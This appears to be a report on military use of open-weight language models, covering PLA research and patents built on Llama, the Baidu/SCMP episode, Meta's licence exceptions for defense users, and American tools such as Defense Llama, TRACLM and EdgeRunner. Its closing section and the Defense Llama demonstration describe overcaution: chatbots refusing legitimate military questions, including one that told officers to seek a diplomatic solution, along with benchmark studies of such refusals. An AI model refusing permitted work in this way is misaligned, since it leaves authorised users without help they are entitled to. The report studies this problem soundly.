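The NORINCO work was at an earlier stage. Three authors from one of the company's institutes presented it at a systems engineering conference in August 2024. It dealt with computer-generated forces, the software-controlled troops and vehicles that trainees fight in a military simulation. These forces traditionally follow written rules, such as taking cover when under fire, so a trainee who has met them several times can guess what they will do next.

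According to Cheung, the researchers wanted to use Llama 2 to make the opponent less predictable. Given a description of the terrain, the enemy's movements and the threats, the model would choose a plan and write varied scripts for the units to follow. The researchers considered the largest version, which has 70 billion weights. It needs 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, or about 35 gigabytes after 4-bit compression, and a tank manufacturer could afford the hardware for either.

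The evidence suggests a proposal more than a working system. The paper has a diagram of a loop for training the model, so its authors had worked out at least part of a method. Cheung also cites it for the claim that training on human feedback has improved language models in simulated military exercises, which might point to a prototype. But Cheung gives no measurements, and elsewhere describes the NORINCO team as "exploring" a method that could improve PLA training.

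Fluent orders would not show that the method works, because a language model can write a plan that reads well but that no real commander would follow. Trainees would then practise against an unrealistic enemy. NORINCO could test for this by having experienced officers play against both the old and the new simulated forces without knowing which is which.

The Yueqing project is not military, since China's police answer to the Ministry of Public Security, not the PLA. Cheung describes how Llama would pull the important details out of reports, summarise incidents and sort them by type, which would leave officers more time for emergencies. Cheung also describes a more ambitious task, in which the model would use social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records to predict which problems the police should deal with first.

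Cheung writes that this could work "in theory" and that its implementation is "being studied". No test or prototype has been reported. Cheng Shi and Ye Chunyang published the main paper, which has "Challenges and Reflections" in its title, in a Zhejiang police college's journal in August 2024. Cheung cites their complaint that Llama's general training data lacks specialised material. The police could check the summaries fairly easily against ones that officers had written, but predictions would be harder to check because crime records partly reflect where the police have already been looking.

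### Patent applications and the foreign models they name

Patent applications show more of what Chinese military institutions want from these models. Haver found the six below in a study of generative AI for military intelligence. NUDT is the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

| Filed | Applicant | Proposed use | Foreign models that Haver lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AMS War Research Institute | Turning internet reports into datasets of political and economic events | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo |
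| September 2024 | AMS Systems Engineering Institute | Summarising public material for intelligence staff | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, several versions of Llama, and Google DeepMind's Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow |
| September 2024 | NUDT | Extracting events from text | None |
| October 2024 | NUDT | Processing satellite imagery | Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B |
| October 2024 | A NORINCO research academy | Supporting every stage of intelligence work | None |
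| December 2024 | AMS Military Science Information Research Center | Writing Chinese news briefs from English-language websites | Llama and BLOOM |

Google DeepMind never released Gopher, Chinchilla or Sparrow to the public, so the Systems Engineering Institute almost certainly named them in its patent application as examples of the technology, not as models it had used. The October application from NUDT is stronger evidence of use, because it repeatedly refers to using two Meta models, both small enough to run on one good graphics card. Its diagrams also carry OpenAI's logo, but Haver could not tell whether the university had used any OpenAI tool.

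The December application is the closest to ChatBIT. Its first inventor, Geng Guotong, is also one of ChatBIT's authors. Both documents describe general models as lacking the understanding and judgment that military open-source intelligence needs, and both propose fine-tuning a general model to address this. The application mentions Llama as one of several options, along with BLOOM (an open model from an international research project called BigScience) and three Chinese families of models.

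NORINCO's academy based its proposal on ChatGLM, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. The academy would fine-tune the model on public information, reports from human agents, intercepted signals, satellite and map data, and technical intelligence on weapons. Military specialists would check part of the training set and add to it. The patent office granted the patent in May 2025, which means that examiners accepted the invention as new and workable on paper. Examiners don't test how well a military model analyses intelligence.

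Haver concludes that the PLA and China's defense industry have "very likely" used foreign models to create intelligence tools, and that these very likely include models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience. The study follows the US intelligence community's scale, on which "very likely" means a probability of 80 to 95%. The ChatBIT paper alone is enough to support the judgement about Meta. The evidence for BigScience is weaker. Part of it comes from DataExa, a Chinese defense contractor that announced in October 2023 that the platform behind its "Tianji" military model included ChatGLM, Llama and BigScience's BLOOM. A company video from the following month shows the intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM, so the finished product may not have relied on Llama or BLOOM.

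DataExa also claims that Tianji serves more than 70 military uses, but Haver warns readers to treat this kind of seller's claim with scepticism. Haver concludes that the patents indicate the PLA is likely serious about testing and using generative AI for intelligence.

### What a paper can prove, and the Baidu case

Research papers are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has. The PLA has published no official guidance on how AI fits into its idea of "intelligentized" warfare, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Outside analysts therefore read thousands of articles and commentaries by Chinese strategists and defense academics to gauge the country's thinking. A paper with a measured result also shows that its authors built something, but showing that a unit uses the tool would require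 other evidence, such as a delivery record or an account from its users. Papers can also make the PLA look less capable than it is, because it has good reason to keep its best work secret.

The PLA could also misread its own experiments. Haver describes six possible outcomes of its work on generative AI, from large improvements in intelligence to large failures. In the worst, experiments go badly but the PLA believes they went well. A reward score that rises without protection improving, or a chatbot score that favors familiar wording, could contribute to that kind of mistake.

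The Chinese search company Baidu lost about a tenth of its market value in January 2024 because of a misread paper. On Friday 12 January, the South China Morning Post's *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* reported on the paper, which was by researchers at a PLA university under the Strategic Support Force, the branch then responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare. The newspaper said the force had an experimental military AI that turned sensor data and front-line reports into words or images, passed them to Baidu's Ernie and to Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlyTek, and then wrote follow-up questions without human involvement. The first version of the story described a "physical link" between the military system and the two chatbots.

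Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024), a post in a newsletter on Chinese affairs, examined the research article and found no military AI in it. The researchers had proposed one, a "situation awareness agent" that would predict how a battle might develop, and called their work a preliminary idea and attempt. The experiments section contained three prompts and three answers.

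Two of the prompts went to Ernie and concerned the American air strikes on Libya in 1986, although the newspaper had written of an invasion in 2011. In the first, the researchers listed the forces on both sides and the main targets, and asked how the Americans would organize the attack. They told Ernie to assume two phases, first destroying the air defenses and then striking the targets, and asked for the reconnaissance route in the first phase. The part of the answer that they printed assigns aircraft to tasks but gives no route. In the second prompt, they asked how Libya should respond, and Ernie's suggestions included concentrating air-defense missiles around Tripoli and Benghazi. For the third, they gave Spark a map from the 1991 Gulf War and asked where the American and allied units would go next.

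The newspaper reported that the models had successfully predicted the next American move. This was a very weak test. The prompt had supplied the two phases of the attack, and Pekingnology points out that the models' training data could have included accounts of these famous operations. The researchers found Ernie's answers too general, though they thought the map had made Spark's more specific. A better test would have used an invented battle, or one fought after the models' training ended, and compared the answers with predictions from officers.

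Part of the misunderstanding came from a Chinese word meaning "fully automatic". The researchers had used it to describe how machine prediction of battles should work, but the newspaper applied it to a process it presented as already running. Pekingnology argues that people had typed in the prompts, as any chatbot user does. But its conclusion that there was "no link with PLA" goes too far, because PLA researchers had put military questions to Ernie and wanted to build a military system around such models. They had not yet built it, and nothing in the article suggested that Baidu had helped them.

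The South China Morning Post later changed its wording to say that the laboratory had "tested its AI system on" the two chatbots. TechNode's *Baidu denies report of partnership with Chinese military organizations* (2024) also reports that the newspaper removed the claim of a physical link. The new wording still implied that a military AI existed, and the Associated Press repeated it in *Tech firm Baidu denies report that its Ernie AI chatbot is linked* (2024), carried by The Week. According to Pekingnology, the newspaper did not flag the change on its page until 6:04 on Monday evening, after a full day's trading.

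By then Baidu's Hong Kong shares had closed 11.5% lower at HK$100.50, while the broader market was flat, according to *Baidu slides 10% after report links Ernie AI to Chinese military*. Pekingnology puts the loss at HK$36 billion. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that investors feared Washington might respond with sanctions. Analysts called the fall excessive, and on Tuesday the shares rose by as much as 4.3% before giving up some of the gain.

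Baidu had denied any partnership with the university on Saturday, two days before the fall. It said that it knew nothing of the project and that if the researchers had used its model, they must have used the public version. On Monday it added that it had provided no special service and that the researchers had only written prompts and received answers, as Xu (2024) also reported in *Baidu’s ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot Is Not Linked to Chinese Army*. Ernie was a closed model at the time, so the questions had gone through a service that Baidu controlled, but a question about a 1986 air raid would have given the company little reason to suspect a military researcher was asking.

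## Meta's opening of Llama to US defense agencies and contractors

On 4 November 2024, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the company was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to the private companies that support them. Meta publicized this work, whereas Baidu had denied working with China's armed forces in January 2024 and saw its shares fall despite the denial.

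Clegg named 14 partners. Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets, Anduril builds drones, and Palantir sells data software to armies and intelligence agencies. Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen, Deloitte and Leidos provide consulting and technical services to the government. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, Databricks, Snowflake and Scale AI are cloud and data companies. Fortune pointed out that Meta was an investor in Scale AI, which is also a defense contractor.

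Most of the uses Clegg described were office and workshop tasks. Oracle was building a tool to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin was using Llama to write code, analyse data and improve business processes. Scale AI's work was closer to combat. It was fine-tuning Llama for national security teams, whose missions included planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses. Clegg gave no test results for any of these projects.

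Clegg also argued in the post that government use of Llama would help establish an American standard for open models. He expected the world to settle on a common standard as these models improved and spread, just as it had with the operating systems Linux and Android. This would happen with or without the United States, and the standard would be used in manufacturing, finance and online commerce around the world. Clegg thought democracies would be better off if it was American.

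The last step of the argument is the weakest because defense agencies add few users, although their approval may reassure other buyers. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Meta's objection to ChatBIT, because if Llama became the world's standard, Chinese laboratories would use it too, including some that work with the PLA. Llama lost its lead less than a year later, when Alibaba's Qwen models passed it in downloads on Hugging Face.

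### The ban and the users Meta exempted

Meta's position on military users changed several times between 2023 and 2025.

| Date | Terms | Position on military users |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Licence for the first Llama | Noncommercial research only, by applicants whom Meta approved case by case |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 acceptable use policy | No military use or espionage by anyone |
| November 2024 | Exception for the United States | Defense and national security agencies and their contractors may use Llama |
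| November 2024 | Exception for four allies | The same for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| 2025 | Llama 4 acceptable use policy | The general ban again, in the same words |
| September 2025 | Wider exception | Access for France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and NATO and EU institutions |

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* lists purposes for which users promise not to use the model or let others use it. Its section on activities that risk death or bodily harm prohibits "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and anything subject to ITAR, the American regulations on exporting weapons and technical data about them. Separate clauses prohibit weapon development and malware.

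The policy lists military use as an example of a dangerous activity, which suggests that Meta meant to ban all of it. The heading leaves some doubt, because a contractor could argue that the ban does not cover work that puts nobody at risk, such as summarising repair manuals. The ITAR clause removes much of that doubt for a company like Lockheed Martin, whose engineers work with export-controlled designs.

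ChatBIT's makers used the first Llama, so its February 2023 licence applied, not the Llama 2 policy. They might have described a university experiment as noncommercial research, but they would still have needed Meta's approval. Deploying the tool in an intelligence office would have gone beyond research. The AVIC engineers who planned radar jamming with Llama 2 could not make the research argument, because the Llama 2 policy plainly forbade military use.

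Meta's November 2024 exception depends on who the user is. ChatBIT answered intelligence analysts' questions about an American military laboratory. Meta would allow a Pentagon contractor to fine-tune Llama to answer the same kind of question about a Chinese laboratory. Scale AI's work on adversaries' weaknesses would break Meta's rules if a NORINCO institute did it.

Meta treats another forbidden use in the opposite way, with a rule that depends on the task alone. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a help page for developers, gives the example of a company that manages the electric grid of the city of Burlington. The company may not use Llama to run the grid, even if the government has certified it as an operator of critical infrastructure.

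Meta has never added the exception to its published terms. In July 2026, the Llama 2 policy on its website still banned military use and exempted no one. Meta put the same ban in its Llama 3 policy and repeated it in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which it wrote after Clegg's announcement. According to the help page, government agencies and partners that want to use Llama for a prohibited purpose should email Meta, which considers requests case by case.

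Meta can legally grant this permission because the owner of a licence can always allow someone more than the licence does. It can also refuse any army without rewriting its terms. However, outsiders cannot see what conditions a permission carries. Clegg named no use, such as choosing targets, that remained off limits. The post left it to governments to use AI ethically and lawfully, and cited the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a nonbinding US-led statement. Meta could not check how governments used a downloaded model, as its help page acknowledges.

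Before Meta made its exception in November 2024, its ban on military use probably restrained American contractors more than Chinese researchers. Lockheed Martin has lawyers, assets in the United States and a reputation with its customers, so breaching Meta's licence could harm it. An institute of the Academy of Military Sciences faces little of that risk. The American companies could already download the model files, and the exception gave them permission to use them for defense work.

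### The exceptions for allies

Clegg had mentioned America's "closest allies" without naming any. Deccan Herald reported that a Meta spokesperson then named Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States. Meta told Mobile World Live that both government agencies and contractors in the four countries would have access.

Clegg's successor, Joel Kaplan, announced the wider exception in September 2025, in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025). It names five US allies and also covers NATO's institutions, but NATO membership alone did not give the Polish army, for example, access. Kaplan wrote that Meta might add more countries "in consultation with the US government".

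European companies may face a second obstacle, because the public terms for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 do not let companies based in the European Union use the multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. A French drone maker that wanted Llama to interpret photographs would need Meta to waive both this restriction and the military ban, and Kaplan's post discusses neither. The French defense ministry could more easily buy a finished product from an American contractor, because the restriction does not apply to European customers of companies based outside the EU.

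Kaplan also argued that Llama suits secret work because governments can run and fine-tune it on their own machines, which a PLA laboratory with a copy of the weights can also do.

### Whether the Reuters report caused the change

Startup Daily, an Australian technology site, stressed that Meta's decision came "just three days after" Reuters reported on ChatBIT. The timing suggests that Meta may have opened Llama to the Pentagon to repair the damage from that report, but does not prove it.

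On 30 October, two days before the report appeared, Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's quarterly earnings call that the company was now working with the public sector "to adopt Llama across the US government" (Meta, 2024). The remark did not mention defense. In *Meta is pushing for the government to use its AI*, an article for The Verge, Heath (2024) wrote that this raised a lot of important questions.

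Clegg's post is stronger evidence on the military side because it describes work already in progress. Scale AI was fine-tuning the model, and Lockheed Martin had built it into the system its staff use to develop AI. The Reuters report appeared on a Friday and Clegg's post on the following Monday. The companies could not have agreed terms with Meta and done this work over a weekend. Lockheed Martin must either have had permission earlier or have thought that writing code and improving business processes fell outside the ban.

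The Reuters report therefore did not cause Meta to start supplying defense contractors, but it may have influenced when Meta announced the policy and what Clegg wrote. Meta had given Reuters a comment for the story, so it knew before 1 November that the story was coming, and possibly before the earnings call. Clegg did not mention ChatBIT or the ban, but he warned that China and other competitors were racing to develop their own open models. He also wrote that Meta was pleased to "confirm" the arrangement, a word that would fit either a follow-up to Zuckerberg's remark or a response to bad press.

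Other explanations for the date are possible. The United States held its presidential election on 5 November, and a company might want its support for the military on record before a new administration arrived. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Anthropic would also offer its Claude models to US intelligence and defense agencies. Anthropic had no Llama scandal to recover from, which suggests that government demand would have drawn Meta in even without the scandal. The dates of the contractors' agreements with Meta would be much better evidence, but Clegg does not give them.

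### Criticism and Meta's interests

Startup Daily wrote that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy. Meta can waive its own terms, so the complaint is better understood as an objection on principle to the company supplying Llama to an army after telling the public it was not for military use. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* also called the decision a major change in Meta's policy on military applications.

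It is debatable how firm a principle Meta had abandoned. The Llama 2 policy gives no argument against military work and groups the ban with those on illegal drugs, self-harm and the operation of heavy machinery, some of which look more like legal precautions than moral commitments. Still, the wording was plain, and a developer who read it in 2023 had good reason to believe that Meta would not invite armies to use the model.

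Outside developers have the best grounds for complaint about Meta's exception for US defense agencies and contractors. Clegg credited open source's progress partly to "the contributions of thousands of developers around the world". Some of them may have improved Llama, or software for running it, while the published terms prohibited use in warfare. The exception let contractors use that work to plan military operations, and Meta did not ask the developers.

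Startup Daily also raised a concern about people who use Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, because some versions of these apps run on Llama. Running the same model in a messaging app and a defense office does not send anyone's messages to that office. The concern is more serious if Meta trains its models on users' posts, because those posts then help shape a model that armies use.

Fortune read Clegg's post mainly as an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that discriminate against particular people or fields of work. Llama's licence already excluded military use, and with the exception, Meta also began to distinguish between military users by country.

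Meta had a commercial reason to want Llama in government, which Zuckerberg had explained to investors in the same earnings call. As more people adopt Llama and it comes closer to being the industry standard, Meta's own products benefit more from the resulting improvements. A contractor that makes Llama run faster on a small computer may therefore save Meta money. This motive is compatible with Clegg's patriotic argument, but Meta would have had it even if China had no AI industry.

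Meta also had a political interest in opening Llama to defense users. American senators had already criticised it for releasing weights that it could not recall, and ChatBIT gave critics of open release an example of Chinese military use. Governments find it harder to restrict open models when their own armed forces depend on them. There is no direct evidence that Meta acted for this reason, but Clegg and Kaplan both present the military uses of Llama as a reason to support open models in general. By September 2025 Kaplan was citing the US government's AI Action Plan as recognising that widespread adoption of such models helps to maintain American leadership.

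Meta argues that China would develop and spread open models anyway, so withholding American ones from the US military would only weaken the American side. This is a reasonable argument for the exception, but a weaker one for releasing the weights to everyone, because Meta could have supplied the Pentagon with a private model. Anthropic offered the same agencies closed models. The case for public release has to rest on its wider benefits, such as cheaper software and outside research, and on the claim that the PLA gains little from one more open model.

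By 2025 Meta also had defense projects of its own. Kaplan described a pilot with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command to test whether AI and augmented reality could speed up routine repairs, and a partnership with Anduril to develop wearable equipment for soldiers. By then Llama's licence was one part of a larger business relationship with the armed forces, although these later projects are weak evidence of what Meta intended in November 2024.

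### Meta's open models at the end of 2026

Meta still releases open weights, though for a period it kept its newest models closed. On 10 August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model distilled from its larger Muse system to run on people's own computers, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). At 4 bits per weight, the model needs at least 15 gigabytes of memory, so one good graphics card can run it.

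Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, welcomed the change from the "janky Llama licenses of old". *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) presents the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Amanda Brock, head of the British industry body OpenUK, calls Apache a true open-source licence without commercial restrictions.

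If the Apache 2.0 licence is the only condition on using Glimmer, Meta has dropped its military ban for this model. A PLA institute would then have the same permission from Meta as Lockheed Martin, and American agencies would not need an exception. This remains unsettled because Baseten, a company that hosts the model, describes use of Glimmer on its *Meta AI* page as subject to "its terms and usage policy" as well as to Apache 2.0.

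Meta attached more conditions to its next release, Muse Spark Open, a much larger model whose weights it published on 15 October. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as built for coding and long, multi-step tasks. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that anyone could download it from Hugging Face and several cloud services.

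The model comes under a new Muse Model License. Meta's announcement describes the license only as having limited commercial terms and letting many developers use the model for free. It does not mention military users, and the Llama ban and its exceptions do not automatically apply to a model with a different license. Meta gave the model extra safety training because of the risks of open weights, and reported that it met the company's internal thresholds for release.

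Muse Spark Open is far more useful to a military than the Llama models in the Chinese papers, and it can still run on an isolated network. Meta ran it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. That provides about 1.25 bytes of memory per weight, so the model fits if each weight takes up one byte or less. Although it has more than 60 times as many weights as the Llama model behind ChatBIT, an office without a data centre could use it for secret work.

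Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta has kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. A military that wants to use Muse Wonder has to go through a service that Meta controls, and Meta can refuse it access.

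## American military tools built on open-weight models

On the day of Clegg's post, Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that its engineers had added Llama to LMText Navigator, a program that staff use to process large amounts of company data on Lockheed's own computers. By the company's count, more than 40,000 employees in the United States were already using the program, though this may include people who used it before Llama was added. The users are civilians who design and build weapons for the armed forces. The announcement gives no figures for the time or money the tool saves.

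Oracle's tool for aircraft maintenance documents would reach the armed forces more directly. Clegg's description of it, which Fortune repeated, gives no figures for how much faster or more accurately technicians diagnose faults. An air force could measure both by timing technicians with and without the tool and counting how often they found the right fault. It would also need to check what the summaries leave out, since a missing safety warning could matter more than the time saved.

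### Defense Llama

Scale AI built a chatbot for military users. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reports that the company had spent the past year fine-tuning Llama 3. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so Scale AI must have spent the first months on an earlier model or on preparing data. Either way, it started long before Meta announced its exception for defense work.

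The training data included military doctrine (the armed forces' official operating guidance), international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. Scale AI fine-tuned the model on examples, then used human feedback to adjust its tone. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama*, the answers follow the house style of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The company has not said how many examples it used.

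Dan Tadross, who runs Scale AI's work for the federal government, told DefenseScoop that some users in the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations around the world, already had access to the tool. He would not name the units or the classified networks. Although Tadross works for the seller, his claim is specific and the Pentagon could easily have contradicted it. It is therefore reasonable evidence that military staff could use the tool in November 2024, though not that they relied on it.

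The only public test was a demonstration at Scale AI's office, where Tadross asked Defense Llama and another commercial model the same questions. These included which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least damage to a nearby civilian building, and what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. Defense Llama answered both at length, and the other model declined both. The demonstration showed that Scale AI had gotten the model to answer such questions, but a reporter watching it could not tell whether the advice on munitions was sound.

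The Intercept (2024) showed munitions experts a similar exchange from Scale AI's website, in which Defense Llama recommends guided bombs for destroying a concrete building. The experts found factual errors in the answer and also objected to the question, because nobody can choose a weapon for a building knowing only that it is made of concrete. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, said that the answer mixed up warhead versions and referred to a 500-pound penetrating bomb that does not exist in the American arsenal. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, thought the answer was most dangerous for users without munitions training, who would be less likely to notice the mistakes.

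Scale AI replied that the picture was a hypothetical example and did not represent the deployed model's output. It later added a caption saying "for demo purposes only". The experts had indeed judged an advertisement rather than the product, but Scale AI chose the example and has published no accuracy scores that would support a better opinion of the model.

### The Army's TRACLM

The US Army has published much more about its own models than Scale AI has about Defense Llama. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, Ruiz and Sell (2024) describe three generations of TRACLM, which they built at the Research and Analysis Center of Army Futures Command.

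The project grew out of an Army experiment in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched. Analysts at the center used T0, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to summarise documents and sort them by topic on classified networks. T0 often did well but struggled with Army jargon and descriptions of equipment. The experiment, known from the center's own account, is one of the clearest published cases of an American military office using an open model for real work.

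For the first TRACLM, the team fine-tuned RedPajama, another open model of about that size. The second used Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and the third used Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral. Ruiz and Sell published their paper in October 2024, when the Llama 2 policy still banned military use. Meta announced its exception the following month. Unless Meta had given permission privately, the US Army had broken the same rule as the AVIC engineers who used Llama 2 to plan radar jamming.

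The training text came from more than 4,300 unclassified documents on the Army's publications website, about 80 million tokens. For the third version, the team had Mixtral, a larger open model, write a question and answer from each passage and then grade the pair. Mixtral had up to ten attempts per passage, and the team dropped passages that never produced a good pair. This produced about 500,000 pairs, which the team mixed with 300,000 general ones. Training took 26 hours on four A100 chips.

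Ruiz and Sell also built the test, MilBench. One part contains 577 multiple-choice questions from courses at the US Military Academy and the Army's staff college. Four other parts use sentences from military texts, with questions such as whether one sentence correctly follows another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the Army tests and on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge.

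| Model | Army course questions | Does this sentence follow? | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM, third version | 69.9 | 85.6 | 61.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.8 | 75.1 | 52.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 62.6 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 59.5 | 66.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 70.3 | 57.9 | 68.1 |

The table compares TRACLM with Mistral Instruct and Zephyr, two general chatbots made from the same base model. ChatBIT's developers left out this kind of comparison. TRACLM beat both chatbots by 7 to 9 points on the course questions. It also beat Mistral Instruct by 9 points on general knowledge, so some of its gain on the course questions may be unrelated to the Army. The 300,000 general pairs could account for part of it.

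Llama 3, which had no Army-specific training, scored 3 points higher than TRACLM on the course questions, a difference of about 17 questions that could be due to chance. Still, an Army office that wanted a chatbot to answer these questions could have done about as well with a newer general model. TRACLM's biggest lead was on the sentence test, which measures a skill less useful to a soldier. That test also draws on Army doctrine, so TRACLM may have benefited from seeing similar text in training.

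Ruiz and Sell print an exchange in which TRACLM lists the Army's eight principles of sustainment, the doctrine for keeping troops supplied, and credit it with "perfect recall". Seven of the eight match the Army's sustainment manual, ADP 4-0, but TRACLM wrote "awareness" where the manual has "integration". TRACLM still did far better than Zephyr, whose list shared no item with the manual. But the wrong word looked plausible enough for two Army analysts to print the list as a success, and a junior officer would be even less likely to catch the error.

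### EdgeRunner 20B and the comparison with GPT-5

In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) compare a small military model with GPT-5, then one of the best closed models. They work for EdgeRunner AI, an American company that sells language models for use on soldiers' own devices. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, one of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, on 1.6 million questions and answers that other language models had written from military documents and websites.

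The company made four test sets. Current and former soldiers helped make them by writing questions or checking ones that an AI had drafted.

- Combat arms, mainly infantry: 180 questions
- Combat medicine: 446 questions
- Cyber operations: 142 questions
- General military knowledge: 5,000 questions

The models wrote free-form answers, and a judge model based on Llama 3.3 graded them. This method is better than the word counting in ChatBIT's test.

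Both models can do more or less reasoning before they answer, so the team ran each test at three reasoning settings, for a total of twelve comparisons. EdgeRunner's model won three, GPT-5 won two, and seven had no clear winner. FitzGerald and colleagues describe EdgeRunner's model as matching or exceeding GPT-5 with two exceptions.

The ties don't show that the models were equally good. On the cyber questions, at the middle setting, EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors than GPT-5, but this counted as a tie because, with only 142 questions, the margin of error was larger than the gap. EdgeRunner's model lost most clearly in combat medicine, where a wrong answer could kill someone. At the highest setting, it made about 69% more errors than GPT-5 on those questions.

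The comparison is more reliable on the 5,000 general questions. At the middle setting, EdgeRunner's model made 5.4% fewer errors than GPT-5. The company reports errors only relative to GPT-5, so a reader cannot tell whether both models did very well or both did poorly. EdgeRunner AI also keeps the questions secret, citing national security, but offers to let American service members and civil servants audit them.

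The test probably also favoured EdgeRunner's model because the company produced three of the four test sets with a version of the software that generated the training data. The team removed questions that closely matched the training examples, but training on the same kind of documents, with questions in the same style, would still give the model an advantage. In practice, a GPT-5 user could also give it the relevant manual to read. The main results don't include gpt-oss-20b before its military training, so they don't show how much the 1.6 million examples improved its performance.

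Even with these weaknesses, the result is impressive for a model that fits on a laptop. On six general tests at three settings each, fine-tuning caused a significant loss only in school mathematics at the lowest setting.

### Why a military wants the weights

The military can use a language model for secret work without choosing an open one, because a supplier can install a closed model in a secure government data centre and keep control of the weights. Anthropic's closed model Claude was running on classified American networks, inside Palantir's Maven system, before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

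An open model is more useful where a data centre can't be reached. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that in a war an enemy can destroy the data centre or cut the connection to it. Their base model generated 262 tokens a second on a computer with a high-end gaming graphics card, 95 on a MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air. They estimate that an average answer takes 2,625 tokens, including the reasoning, which would take 10 seconds on the computer with the gaming card and almost two minutes on the MacBook Air. A two-minute wait is acceptable for planning a supply run but slow for a medic with a bleeding patient.

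How much money a local model saves depends on the task. FitzGerald and colleagues estimated that sending 25 questions to GPT-5 each working day would cost $249 a year, too little to justify buying new laptops. A program that used it to check a stream of data every minute, day and night, would cost $14,454 a year. A local model has no fee per question, but their comparison leaves out the price of the hardware.

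Holding the weights also lets a military control changes to the model. It can test one version and keep it for years, or train it further without showing the supplier any secret material. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* notes that open-source software is already present in more than 96% of civil and military codebases, so defense agencies are used to maintaining code they did not write. But engineers cannot read a model's billions of weights to see what they do, as they can with lines of code. A model kept unchanged also falls behind newer ones. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, a product page, still names Llama 3 as the base for its military models, although Meta has released several stronger models.

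The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a practical example of dependence on a supplier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for all lawful purposes and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. About six months later, in September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. A federal district judge had ruled the Pentagon's actions illegal, and a second case was still before an appeals court.

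With an open model, the Pentagon would have kept a working copy throughout such a dispute. But Michael's remedy was to have several suppliers, most of which sell closed models, and Maven's users had switched months earlier. Having a second closed model ready solves much of the same problem, unless all the suppliers set similar conditions. A copy of the weights would be most valuable in that case.

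#### Refusals of military questions

Training a chatbot to refuse requests about violence can also block legitimate military work. Tadross described an exercise in which officers asked a chatbot about an operation and it advised them to seek a diplomatic solution. Scale AI made Defense Llama partly to reduce such refusals.

How often models refuse military questions depends heavily on the questions. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Virginia Tech gave 21 open and closed models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the American rules on using force and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7% of them. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), US Army veterans wrote questions that current models were likely to refuse, and models answered between 1.5% and 66.7% of them. This shows that some military subjects cause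 many refusals, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would meet one, because the veterans chose questions likely to be refused. The *ARMOR 2025* result probably understates the problem, since Johns and colleagues had removed violent wording from their questions and offered a choice of answers.

Wrong answers were far more common than refusals in the Virginia Tech test. Mistral 7B, a small open model, got about 19% wrong. An officer who gets a refusal can look elsewhere, but may not notice a wrong statement of the rules on using force. The best open models did much better, nearly matching GPT-4o (95.4%), a closed model from OpenAI. Llama 4, an American model, scored 94.3%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.8%, although the test covered American rules.

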